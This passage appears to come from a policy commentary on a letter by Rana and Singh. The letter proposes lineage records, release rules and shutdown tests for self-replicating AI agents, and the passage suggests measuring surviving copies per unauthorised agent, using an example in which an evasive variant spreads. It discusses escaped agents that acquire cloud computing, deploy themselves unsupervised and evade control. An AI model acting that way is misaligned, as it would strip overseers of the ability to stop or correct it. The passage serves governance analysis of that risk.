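Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, merged models and other parts. These records would fill some of the gaps in the Hugging Face data and let researchers estimate selection inside companies. They would be less useful for an escaped agent, because nobody would register its copies, so the proposed release rules may matter more. Those rules would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, and would require tests to confirm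 that they can be shut down.

These rules are clear, but the letter gives no figures for how much heritable change or selection is too much. A useful measure would be the average number of surviving copies each unauthorised agent leaves. Regulators would need to estimate it separately for each variant, because an overall average can hide a dangerous one. In the example of the 1,000 agents, the overall average in the first round was only 0.80, but the evasive variant's was 1.6.
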